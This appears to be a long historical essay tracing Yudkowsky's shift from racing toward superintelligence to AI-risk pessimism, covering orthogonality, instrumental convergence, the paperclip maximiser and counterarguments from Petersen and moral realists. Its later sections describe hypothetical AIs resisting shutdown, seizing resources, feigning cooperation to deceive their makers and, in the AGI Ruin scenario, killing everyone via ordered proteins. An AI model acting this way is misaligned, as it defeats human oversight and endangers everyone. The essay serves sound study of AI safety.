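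The thoughts Yudkowsky gives his younger selves are reconstructions too. In the edition on Read the Sequences, his self from 2000 thinks of Brian Atkins, "He's paying for MIRI right now", although the institute did not yet have that name.

### Checking the dates

| What Yudkowsky said in 2008 | Year he gave | What the dated documents show |
|---|---|---|
| He designed an AI that would find the right goals by itself | 1997 | He was looking for a self-justifying goal in early 1997, but announced the design in September 1998 |
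| He first wondered what an AI should do if life is meaningless | 2000 | A post of September 2000 describes default goals for that case |
| He gave up the open-source "Manhattan Project" | 2001 | He marked much of that plan as obsolete within five weeks of the institute's founding in July 2000 |
| He still hadn't admitted any important mistake | 2001 | In November 2000 he said he had got over assuming that morality was objective, but in April 2001 he still thought superintelligence probably meant super-ethical |
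| He saw that the old design would have killed everyone | Late 2002 | His messages of May 2003 already take the new view |

The records confirm the order of events in the retelling, and most of its dates are right to within about a year. Yudkowsky wrote that he had missed the danger for "six damned years". That is correct if he was counting from his first essay in November 1996 to late 2002, but the design was announced only a little over four years before late 2002.

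*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a wiki page by Yudkowsky and Ruby about the series, puts the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003, whereas *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* gives late 2002. The 2003 date may refer to the last post, *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, rather than to the insight about goals. In any case, the change was complete by May 2004, when Yudkowsky warned readers that he was still using a misleading term, "AI", for what he wanted to build, which he now thought of as a "Really Powerful Optimization Process".

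One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought Yudkowsky had dated the change too late. "If I remember correctly this mostly happened about a year earlier," the reader commented, recalling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". The institute released that document in June 2001, so the reader had either seen a draft or misremembered by some months. But only someone alarmed by the earlier plan would have felt relieved, and to such a person the important change was that Yudkowsky had started designing for safety at all. Yudkowsky was dating his later discovery that he did not know how to design for safety, so both memories may be accurate.

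Some retellings are neater than Yudkowsky's own account. In one, he suddenly realises how close he came to causing an extinction and coins the term "Friendly AI" at the same moment. In fact, he was using the term by September 2000, and in 2008 he deliberately refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world.

### The missing year

Yudkowsky's account skips from 1997 to 2000, and he wrote that his 2000 self "in most respects resembles" his 1997 self. His posts from 1999 show that his views changed more than that.

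On 25 February 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that an AI might believe in objective morality, subjective morality "or even whatever the programmers tell it to", depending on its design and its knowledge. He said it might serve joy, as David Pearce did, or intelligence, as Yudkowsky himself did. Taken alone, this message is close to the view he reached in 2002. A month later, in his reply to Fabulich, he said he had separated the interim goal system from objective morality.

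He was more worried by the end of the year. E. Shaun Russell, another list member, argued that an AI would lack the flexibility to judge particular situations if someone tried to program objective morality into it. On 26 November Yudkowsky answered that this went to "the root of the problem I (and others) are worrying about". He considered his own moral logic sound for a human, but thought it might work badly as the low-level machinery of an AI. He also thought an AI needed enough common sense to avoid "dumb things like converting the entire Universe" into regular polyhedra, which is much the same disaster as the paperclips he wrote about later.

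These posts are the best evidence that the reversal happened in the late 1990s, but they don't prove it. The day after he told Fabulich about the revised design, Yudkowsky assured Lee Daniel Crocker, a list member, that neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were superintelligent enough to have reached "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". He accepted that an AI could start with almost any belief, but he expected enough intelligence to remove the difference. He treated the polyhedra as a programming fault, and in the same message he called his logic "good, solid, and self-swallowing". Five weeks later he published his plan to reach superintelligence by 2010.

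Yudkowsky faced objections and first worried about how to build the machine safely in the late 1990s. He began to doubt the theory behind it in 2000 and gave up the rush to build it in late 2002. Someone who dates the reversal to the 1990s has probably mistaken those objections or worries for a change of mind.

The missing year also complicates one of his claims. In 2008 he wrote that in 2000 he was trying "for the first time" to think technically about putting a morality into an AI without relying on a mysterious "rightness". He had already removed objective morality from the written design in March 1999. But he had put nothing in its place, so the claim is fair if thinking technically means working out what the AI should value. He mentioned in passing that the 2000 attempt was his second at the problem, and that he had "well and truly failed" at the first.

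### Whose reversal was it?

Yudkowsky's posts and design documents record his own thinking in detail but contain little about what the other two founders believed. In the 2008 post, he guesses at Brian Atkins's wishes and does not describe asking him. The post does not mention Sabine Atkins.

The Atkinses may have shared Yudkowsky's trust in superintelligence and lost it when he did. Or they may have assumed from the start that the project would keep people alive, in which case they had no need to change their minds. Yudkowsky's worry about tainting the ethics of their cooperation suggests he thought Atkins might be paying for something he did not want, but it does not establish what Atkins himself believed.

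Other early participants did not all change their views when Yudkowsky did. The reader who welcomed *Creating Friendly AI* seems to have been worried before him. Another reader said in 2008 that he now understood why Yudkowsky had disliked his ideas in 2002, since they resembled the ones Yudkowsky had just rejected. He had kept them, with some refinement. Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, never accepted that disaster was the default outcome. It is therefore safer to attribute the reversal to Yudkowsky than to the founders as a group, and to say that the institute's research changed because he was the one writing it.

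### Did he work it out alone?

Yudkowsky gave other people little credit for changing his mind. In the three posts about the doubt, the insight and the decision to stop, he refers to "some debate" in the early years and describes Emil Gilliam's question about his 2002 draft, but does not mention Bostrom or Fabulich.

Yet Bostrom had pointed out in December 1998 that a mind might recognise what is right without wanting to do it, and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted the passage in his reply. In March 1999, another list member answering Yudkowsky ranked superintelligence as a greater danger than nanotechnology or conventional warfare, as Yudkowsky himself later would. This critic called the two lesser dangers "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and thought Yudkowsky was underestimating superintelligence, which would be "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". The critic preferred no Singularity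 to living at the mercy of such beings.

In February 1999, Yudkowsky praised Bostrom for imagining AIs that were "reasonably alien, non-anthropomorphized". This is perhaps the best evidence for Bostrom's influence. By Yudkowsky's own account, he finally changed his mind in 2002 because he stopped taking the human mind as his starting point, which he had praised Bostrom for doing more than three years earlier.

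The critics may also have prompted the revision of March 1999. Dubrovsky had suggested in December that values might depend on the observer, and Bostrom had argued with Yudkowsky about fundamental values through February. By late March the design no longer assumed that values were the same for everyone. Yudkowsky did not say why he changed it. Fabulich's post of 24 March cannot have been the cause, because Yudkowsky replied the same morning that the section Fabulich attacked was already out of date.

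None of these critics persuaded him at the time, and he instead reached the conclusion through evolution and the plot of a story. Some people didn't need either to reach it. A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, apparently Shane Legg, did not "see what the big deal is", and suggested that this was because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms.

Bostrom therefore has the stronger claim to have seen first that intelligence would not guarantee good behaviour. After resisting Bostrom's argument for years, Yudkowsky probably reached the same conclusion on his own. The argument he had rejected may still have made the idea easier to recognise later, but his posts don't show whether it did. Bostrom has in turn credited Yudkowsky's work and their discussions with shaping his own thinking about AI safety.

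### What readers have made of it

Many readers have taken the series as Yudkowsky meant it, as an honest correction of a serious error. One commenter in 2008 welcomed his "how stupid I have been" posts as a change from the "how smart I am" ones, and another found them useful because they showed a path from stupid to smart. People still link to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, as the essay *Staring into the Abyss as a Core Life Skill* did in December 2022 and MIRI did in its January 2024 mission and strategy update. The old posts support the main point of this reading, that Yudkowsky had held the view he disowned and that he changed what he did as well as what he said.

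Yudkowsky's language also allows a less flattering reading, in which he exchanged one faith in technology for another, but this doesn't explain why his way of reasoning changed too. He wrote that he had been "raised in technophilia" to treasure the future far above his own life, that this technophilia "finally broke", and that his "last trust" broke with it. He expected a superintelligence to decide what happened to everyone both before and after the change. But his response to ignorance was different, since in 1998 he had derived a plan from it and after 2002 he took it as a reason to stop.

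A commenter called Shane (not Shane Legg) doubted that Yudkowsky would ever solve the problem by sitting and thinking. He compared the approach to preparing to write the Great American Novel by quietly paying attention all one's life, and called it "vague to the point of uselessness". He added that someone whose position is "never put to the test" avoids public embarrassment. This is a reasonable complaint about the claim that nearly every AI design would be fatal, since nobody can safely test that. It is a weaker complaint about the insight of 2002, because anyone can check whether a machine that maximises one score could maximise another instead.

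Other readers have asked why they should trust his certainty now when he was so certain before. Cormac, who read the 2008 posts, asked him "how much have your gross past failures affected your confidence in your current thinking", and said that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.

Cormac wanted an answer in terms of probability, and some invented figures show what one would involve. Suppose a reader thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a careful thinker, who is wrong about 10 per cent of his firm convictions, or an overconfident one, who is wrong about 50 per cent. The reader then learns that one firm conviction was wrong. The chance that Yudkowsky is careful falls from 50 per cent to:

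0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = about 17 per cent

But he also confessed the mistake in public. If careful thinkers do that half the time and overconfident ones a tenth of the time, the chance becomes:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 50 per cent

With these figures, the confession exactly offsets the error. A reader who thinks overconfident people often confess to old mistakes, perhaps because confessing makes their new views more convincing, will get a lower number.

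Ben Garfinkel made the fullest version of this case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), arguing that Yudkowsky's track record is a reason to give his estimates less weight. Garfinkel acknowledged at the start that there were obvious reasons to take them seriously. After a long discussion with readers, he wrote that if he wrote it again, he would either leave out his broad conclusion about deference or argue for it more fully, but he stood by some of his other views.

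Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast about nanotechnology is a better example for his doubters than the mistake he confessed. He predicted a nanotechnological catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of human extinction at 70 per cent or more. No such catastrophe came. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an ironic forum post with the motto "Gotta go fast", recalls the forecast and revives his old argument for haste. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* mentions nanotechnology only as a danger he had been right to acknowledge. The forecast did not depend on moral realism, so giving up moral realism did not correct it. The forecast also resembles his later warnings more closely than the confessed error does, since in both the forecast and the warnings he expects a new technology to kill everyone soon.

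Yudkowsky was 19 or 20 when he made that forecast, and he has since told readers to treat everything he wrote up to 2001 as another person's work. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges him only by his teens, but readers who disregard his failures from those years can't still give him credit for the early insights. The forecast has no bearing on whether a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal, which readers can judge from the argument itself. It matters more to people who can't judge the arguments and must decide how far to rely on his confidence.

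## 2003–2026: Which premises of today's pessimism date from these years

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had listed his technical reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

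Most of the premises in these two works were on record by 2004. Yudkowsky lacked or denied some of them while he was racing towards superintelligence. He held others all along but at first drew the opposite conclusion from them. He added a few later, mostly in response to machine learning.

### What Yudkowsky came to accept

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom came close to it in December 1998, when he told Yudkowsky that a mind might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. Yudkowsky reached his own version in late 2002. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and illustrated it with a graph of intelligence against final goals, on which nearly every point is a possible agent. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent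 for long.

In 1998 Bostrom had relied on denying that moral knowledge must motivate, but by 2012 he no longer needed to. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A mind might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires.

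Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom pointed out that the man might still be excellent at planning. He claimed only that such combinations of skill and preference are possible, and noted that it might be hard to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

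Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gathering resources. Bostrom touched on it in March 1999, in a thread about Yudkowsky's AI, when he wrote that a machine slightly better off with our atoms might kill everyone. Yudkowsky listed "convergent" subgoals in 2001. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he concluded that his old design would turn everything into "generic tools". This is an extreme case of instrumental convergence, because the AI would gather tools useful for almost any goal without having a final goal of its own.

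The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the argument to other AI researchers. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he applied the idea to a robot that wants only to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript, reasoned as follows:

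- Better software would help the robot in every future game, so it will try to improve itself.
- A mistaken change to its goal would spoil every future game, so it will make that goal explicit and protect it.
- It can't play chess when it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off.
- More space, time, energy and matter would help it play more or better chess, so it will try to get them, whoever they belong to.

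Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would remove inconsistencies from its own preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever. If each leg costs $50, every circuit costs $150 and brings the driver back to where he began. An AI that examined itself would try to fix such a weakness before anyone exploited it, and would come to behave more and more like a maximiser of expected utility. Roko later questioned this step in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Bostrom was more cautious, and pointed out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies may save resources by keeping them.

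Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in the same 2012 paper. He listed five goals that many agents would share: surviving, keeping their final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that most adults have a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

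He also described cases in which an agent might change its final goals. In one, which resembles his "mind-scan" exception of 1999, an agent whose goals others can inspect adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that they will trust it enough to make deals.

Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an AI seeks. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it gave up nothing it valued by doing so. He thought that rivals or expensive technology might restrain an agent, but that a superintelligence without rivals would often have reason to eliminate threats and take all the matter it could reach. "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources," he wrote.

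Benson-Tilsen and Soares later set out to state this claim mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They found the earlier arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical". Omohundro (2016) complained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute the chess example, though his nine-year-old nephew could follow it.

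Yudkowsky came to take convergence more seriously. In 2001 he denied that it was a "killer problem" and expected that an AI would welcome correction if it treated its goals as guesses. In 2022 he reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself.

### A small target and a single attempt

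Complexity of value is the claim that no short rule captures everything humans care about, and that leaving part of it out can ruin the result. The idea appeared in science fiction long before the Extropians. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the institute, traced it to Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. Yudkowsky made the same point in 1998 when he argued that "human" was badly defined, but he used it only to argue against building in any values. By 2004 he was using it to explain why an AI with roughly the right values could still ruin the future.

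In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asked for much less than an AI that shares human values. He would consider the problem solved if an AI did some powerful and useful job and there were "any survivors". Builders could aim for an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection, but he thought complexity of value made this too hard to get right at the first attempt. They could instead aim for an AI that does a limited job and accepts correction, but instrumental convergence makes this difficult, because an AI with almost any goal has reasons to resist correction.

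Since around the time he changed his mind, Yudkowsky had been telling other builders that few AI designs would turn out well. By 2022 he had another reason to expect that they wouldn't find a good one. Further training can correct an AI's false belief because some of its predictions fail, but no failed prediction exposes a wrong goal that still earns good scores in training. He also thought that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find, and that good goals have no such core. This is a reply to Tim Tyler's comparison with the 747. Engineers can see when an aeroplane doesn't fly, but Yudkowsky expected an AI with a bad goal to pass its tests.

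Yudkowsky's requirement that builders avoid any irreversible error on the first attempt dates from 2001. In late 2002 he accepted that he might make such an error himself. In *AGI Ruin* he blamed most of the danger on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI capable of killing everyone. He thought people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they might build a safe superintelligence in six months.

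Some invented figures show how much retries matter. Suppose each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = about 89 per cent

If a failure kills everyone, the builders get one attempt and their chance is 20 per cent.

Researchers can experiment on weaker AIs first, which may raise the chance of success on the attempt that counts. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help enough, because some problems appear only in more capable AIs, and an AI that understands its situation may behave well to deceive its makers. He had made the point about deception in 2001. In Bostrom's 2012 version, an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people while that led to more digits, then turn on them once it expected to get more by destroying them.

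Yudkowsky realised in 2002 that being the most careful competitor was not enough, because he was "not being graded on a curve", as he put it in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. By 2022 he had also adopted Shane Legg's objection that one group's caution does not stop its rivals. If one laboratory refused to run a dangerous system, he wrote, another would destroy the world two years later. The "anyone" in the book's title therefore covers both the most careful competitor, whose own AI may still be unsafe, and a rival that goes ahead when that competitor holds back.

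### Old premises with a new conclusion

While he was racing to build superintelligence, Yudkowsky believed that an AI could improve itself very fast, that the first superintelligence would decide the fate of the world, and that nobody could stop the competition to build it. He still believed all three after 2002.

In the plan of 2000, the AI called Elisson was to build microscopic machines that would disable nuclear weapons. In *AGI Ruin*, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory. The factory builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once. The two stories require similar abilities from the AI. Yudkowsky at first liked how fast an AI could act because nobody would have time to interfere, and he later feared it for the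 same reason.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how fast AI would improve on their shared blog in 2008. Hanson expected many organisations to improve AI together, with none getting far ahead of the others. In 2022 Yudkowsky still thought fast gains were likely, and warned that they might break many safety measures at about the same time.

In June 2002, a few months before the break, Yudkowsky told a list member that he expected either a successful Singularity or human extinction. He already counted a hostile self-improving AI as "an extermination", but he concluded that to avoid wiping ourselves out, "we need to launch a Singularity".

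Part of that conclusion survived too. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that somebody would need to use an AI to perform a "pivotal act" that would stop everyone else from building a lethal AI. His example was to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which people train AI, though he said he did not advocate this. That example closely resembles Elisson's mission, with chips in place of nuclear weapons. By 2022, however, he thought nobody knew how to build an AI that could perform such an act without killing everyone.

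The use of the competition premise has changed most. In December 1998 Bostrom suggested taking as many precautions as time allowed before launching a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that any delay would do harm, and that circumstances affected only how much. In 2022 he still thought that agreements among the leading builders would only buy time, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He predicted that two years after the leading builder became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. But he no longer saw this as a reason to build superintelligence first.

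These premises do not by themselves lead to today's pessimism, as a 2003 conference paper by Bostrom shows. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals. He thought it might persuade its keepers to release it even if it ran on an isolated computer. He also expected somebody to build one sooner or later if it was possible at all. Yet he concluded that people would run the least risk by developing it "with great care, as soon as possible".

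Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence came first, it could protect people from nanotechnology, so they would face only one of the two dangers. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology, s the risk from a superintelligence built now, and t the risk from one built later:

Chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first = 1 − s

Chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first = (1 − n) × (1 − t)

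If waiting does not make superintelligence any safer, t equals s and it is better to build at once. If n is 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile when it multiplies the chance of surviving superintelligence by more than 1.25. Raising a 50 per cent chance above 62.5 per cent may be difficult, but almost any progress might raise a chance of one in ten thousand above 1.25 in ten thousand. By 2003 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic than Bostrom about a superintelligence built straight away, so he could accept most of Bostrom's premises and still oppose hurrying.

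### Who thought of the paperclips?

The paperclip maximiser, the best-known example in this debate, appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He first uses it to show that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal and would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter" it. Later he describes how a well-meaning team could create such an AI by making a big mistake in designing its goals. The AI then turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

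Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Yudkowsky had already used the example on 11 March, when he told the Extropians list about "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest known use. But he mentioned the paperclips in passing, as if readers might know the example, and Bostrom must have written his paper before the conference. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, but not for the paperclips. The men knew each other, so one may have heard the example from the other, or they may have thought of it separately.

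By February 2004, apparently, Yudkowsky could mention "making lots of paperclips" on SL4 without explaining it. In 2018 he said that as far as he knew the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered writing. LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* used to credit the idea to conversations between the two men around 2003, but its editors later changed it to credit Yudkowsky alone.

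According to the wiki, many readers took the story to be about an AI told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The wiki's editors now call it a "squiggle maximizer", after the tiny molecular shapes such an AI might happen to value.

Bostrom clearly meant a mistake by the designers. Yudkowsky gave no hint in his March 2003 sentence of how the AI got its goal, so that sentence can't confirm his later account. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is better evidence, because in it Yudkowsky warned that an AI "trained on the problem of 'making humans smile'" might acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy. So by 2004 he had the idea that training could produce an unintended goal, whether or not he had it in mind when he first wrote about paperclips.

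### What machine learning added

For years this idea was a side issue. Yudkowsky used it against Hibbard, and in 2006 the two were still arguing about whether Yudkowsky had found a problem "general to supervised learning and reinforcement" or just a flaw in one imagined design. The institute mostly studied AIs whose programmers would write the goal themselves, as Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm said in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They considered a future AI with an explicit utility function and set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents", which learn by maximising reward. They suggested that such agents might be unable to become superintelligent.

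Today's leading AIs are trained by an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well. Nobody writes a utility function into it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such AIs as grown rather than crafted. They argue that training an AI towards a goal does not make it want that goal. One of their examples is sucralose, an artificial sweetener. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people ended up liking sweet things, and then invented a sweetener with practically no energy in it. The table gives made-up scores for three foods.

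| Food | Energy | Sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 10 | 5 |
| Ripe fruit | 100 | 50 |
| Drink with sucralose | 0 | 300 |

For most of history only leaves and fruit were available. An ancestor who wanted energy and one who wanted sweetness would both have chosen the fruit, so natural selection could not favour one over the other. Once somebody invents a sweet drink that contains no energy, the two choose differently. The person who wants sweetness may know that the drink has no energy and that her taste for sugar evolved to help her find some, but knowing this doesn't make the drink taste worse. She may buy it because it has no energy.

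This restates Yudkowsky's 2002 argument. The steel machine would keep making paperclips after learning that its programmers had meant it to make beds, just as the woman keeps buying the drink. In both arguments, greater intelligence makes an agent better at reaching its goal but gives it no reason to replace that goal with the one its makers intended.

In the 2002 argument, programmers chose the AI's goal function and could save themselves by choosing correctly, whereas in the 2025 argument they choose only the training, which can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every case it covers. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore also show that an AI will probably acquire a goal that leaves no place for people. Their main evidence is human evolution, which Yudkowsky called "our one data point" in *AGI Ruin*. Training may work differently from evolution, since its designers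 can choose the examples and change them when they see a problem.

Another premise added later is that neural networks, the trained systems behind modern AI, are opaque. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose thoughts its programmers could read, and in 2002 he still doubted that people could build a mind too alien for them to understand. But in 2004 he wrote that wiping out humanity would be easier than building a Friendly AI, partly because it required only "probing around in AI design space to find a few things that work", without necessarily knowing why.

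By 2022 he thought this was how people were building AI. He called neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers and expected the thinking inside them to be utterly alien. He thought better ways to read them would not be enough. If programmers got a warning that an AI was planning to kill people, they still would not know how to build one that wasn't. If they used such warnings to train the AI, they would partly be teaching it to have dangerous thoughts that were harder to detect.

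The belief that failure is nearly certain goes back to an older claim, which Goertzel called the "Scary Idea" in the post quoted on *Ben Goertzel*. Under that claim, somebody could still solve the problem of an AI's goals first, and Yudkowsky was still trying to. In *AGI Ruin* he added that nobody was on course to solve it in time. He wrote that even an AI that did not kill "literally everyone with probability roughly 1" was too much to ask of existing techniques.

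The call for a worldwide halt came last. In March 1999 a list member answering Yudkowsky had urged rational people to delay the Singularity at "(almost?) any cost", though only until they could become superintelligent themselves. When Bill Joy called for relinquishment in 2000, Yudkowsky opposed it. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful could remove the danger only if progress in hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth", which he mentioned as a condition nobody was close to meeting.

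He called for such a halt in *Time* magazine in March 2023, and he and Soares made it the main proposal of their book. They want an international treaty that puts the most advanced chips under supervision and bans research into more efficient AI, and they want governments to be ready to use force to uphold it. A ban that covers everyone would meet Yudkowsky's own objection of 2000, because it would leave no rival to take over. The treaty would still have to catch the cheats he had expected in 1998. Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than a secret laboratory. But as methods improve, builders need fewer chips to do the same work, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict the research as well.

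## 2001–2026: Does greater intelligence bring better morality after all?

A worldwide ban makes sense only if a superintelligence would not turn out well by itself. Until 2002 Yudkowsky thought that it probably would, and able people still hold versions of that belief. They do not all object to the same thing, because people who warn about superintelligences with worthless goals may be making any of three claims:

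- Such minds are possible. A superintelligence could exist that wants nothing except paperclips.
- Such minds are likely. The methods that companies now use, including their safety training, will probably produce one.
- Such minds are the default. Whatever method people use, they will get one unless they first solve the problem of giving an AI good goals.

Yudkowsky's 2002 insight directly supports the claim that such minds are possible. If a programmer can swap the steel machine's goal without changing its intelligence, then intelligence does not determine the goal. But the example doesn't show which goal a real project would end up with.

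To get from there to the default claim, a pessimist has to assume at least three more things: that builders without a solved theory will almost always fail to give an AI goals that people could live with, that the AI will pursue its goal hard enough to leave no room for people, and that it will be able to overcome their resistance. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each assumption, given the ones before it, should be about 73 per cent sure of all three (0.9³). Someone who gives each an even chance should be only 12.5 per cent sure, although both may be certain that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

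### Petersen: an AI that must learn its goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) took Bostrom's warnings seriously but argued that a superintelligence had a fair chance of becoming ethical by itself. He drew most of his premises from Bostrom's own 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

Petersen began by noting that a paperclip is hard to define. A staple might count, or a C-clamp, or a clip 20 nanometres long, too small to hold paper. A programmer can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.

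This leads to a puzzle that Petersen named after David Hume. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that mining ore is worthwhile by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. It can't check the final goal in the same way, because that goal doesn't serve any further goal. If the AI revises its final goal for a reason, that reason was its real final goal all along, and if it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

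Petersen's way out was coherence. A mind can sharpen a vague goal by making it fit with its other goals and with what it believes about the world. He thought people do this when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good cheer above money. Coherence guides the reasoning, but Petersen considered it too formal to count as a goal itself. From there he reasoned in four steps:

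1. A coherent agent's plans have to hold together over time. He borrowed the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She also knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there.
2. Software can copy itself, split and merge. An AI will therefore find no sharp line between its own future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal, and it will plan for both in the same way.
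3. The AI is itself a successor of the people who built it. To find out what its goal is, it should ask what they were after, and it will discover that they wanted clips that hold paper.
4. No sharp line separates the builders' goals from other people's either. The AI will end up looking for a policy that fits everyone's goals together, which Petersen thought "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". It resembles the procedure that Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition.

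The argument is weak where it moves from descendants to ancestors. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to make sure its successors want them too, but no similar reason to serve its predecessors. Likewise, a woman who plans carefully for her own old age can still become a dentist, even if she knows her parents had her so that somebody would take over the farm.

Petersen could reply that the woman already has goals, whereas the AI is still looking for one. The distinction is fair, but it limits his argument to AIs that treat their goal as unfinished and look to their makers to complete it. Yudkowsky tried to design such an AI in 2001, and he thought its programmers would have to build that attitude in. An AI could also settle the open questions some other way and be just as coherent. Ten yes-or-no questions about what counts as a paperclip allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 definitions, many of which may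 be consistent.

Petersen knew that coherence alone was not enough. He cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering, so he also relied on what an AI would believe about copies and persons. He admitted that his argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of one alloy to one set of measurements. In that case, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". Machine learning may provide another exception, since training can give an AI a definite goal that nobody chose and leave it with no unanswered questions about that goal.

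Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument has six parts, five of which he attributed to Bostrom. A reader who treated the parts as independent and gave each an 82 per cent chance of being true would reach about the same figure (0.82⁶). Petersen offered the estimate as a reason to reconsider how much money to spend on AI safety, but he still wanted people to be very careful.

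### Would a superintelligence discover moral truth?

Some moral realists make a more direct argument, close to the one Yudkowsky accepted as a teenager. A superintelligence would have to master mathematics, whose truths nobody can see or touch. If moral truths exist, a mind that reasons so well in general should be able to find them too. These realists add that a fully rational mind would act on moral truths, just as it would care about pain regardless of which day of the week it occurred.

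The comparison with mathematics is the best part of this argument, but values differ from arithmetic in an important way. An AI that believes 7 × 8 is 54 will eventually contradict itself or order too few parts. An AI that values only paperclips can have consistent beliefs and successful plans, so ordinary reasoning may never give it a reason to reconsider its values. A philosopher can therefore believe in moral truth and still doubt that intelligence leads to it, because much depends on the values a mind starts with.

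Realists can answer that reasoning does more than remove contradictions. People sometimes come to see that something they wanted was never worth wanting, even though they hadn't noticed any inconsistency in their thinking. If reason can give this kind of insight into what is worth wanting, a superintelligence might have a great deal of it. Neither side can settle whether these changes come from reason itself or from other desires people already had, such as sympathy.

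If a mind must have good goals to count as fully rational, a fully rational superintelligence will be good by definition. But companies can still build machines that are intelligent in Bostrom's sense but not fully rational in this one. Some realists also revive Yudkowsky's 1998 wager, which still leaves out the case in which people's lives matter to the people living them but not to the machine.

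### Aaronson's "pretty large angle"

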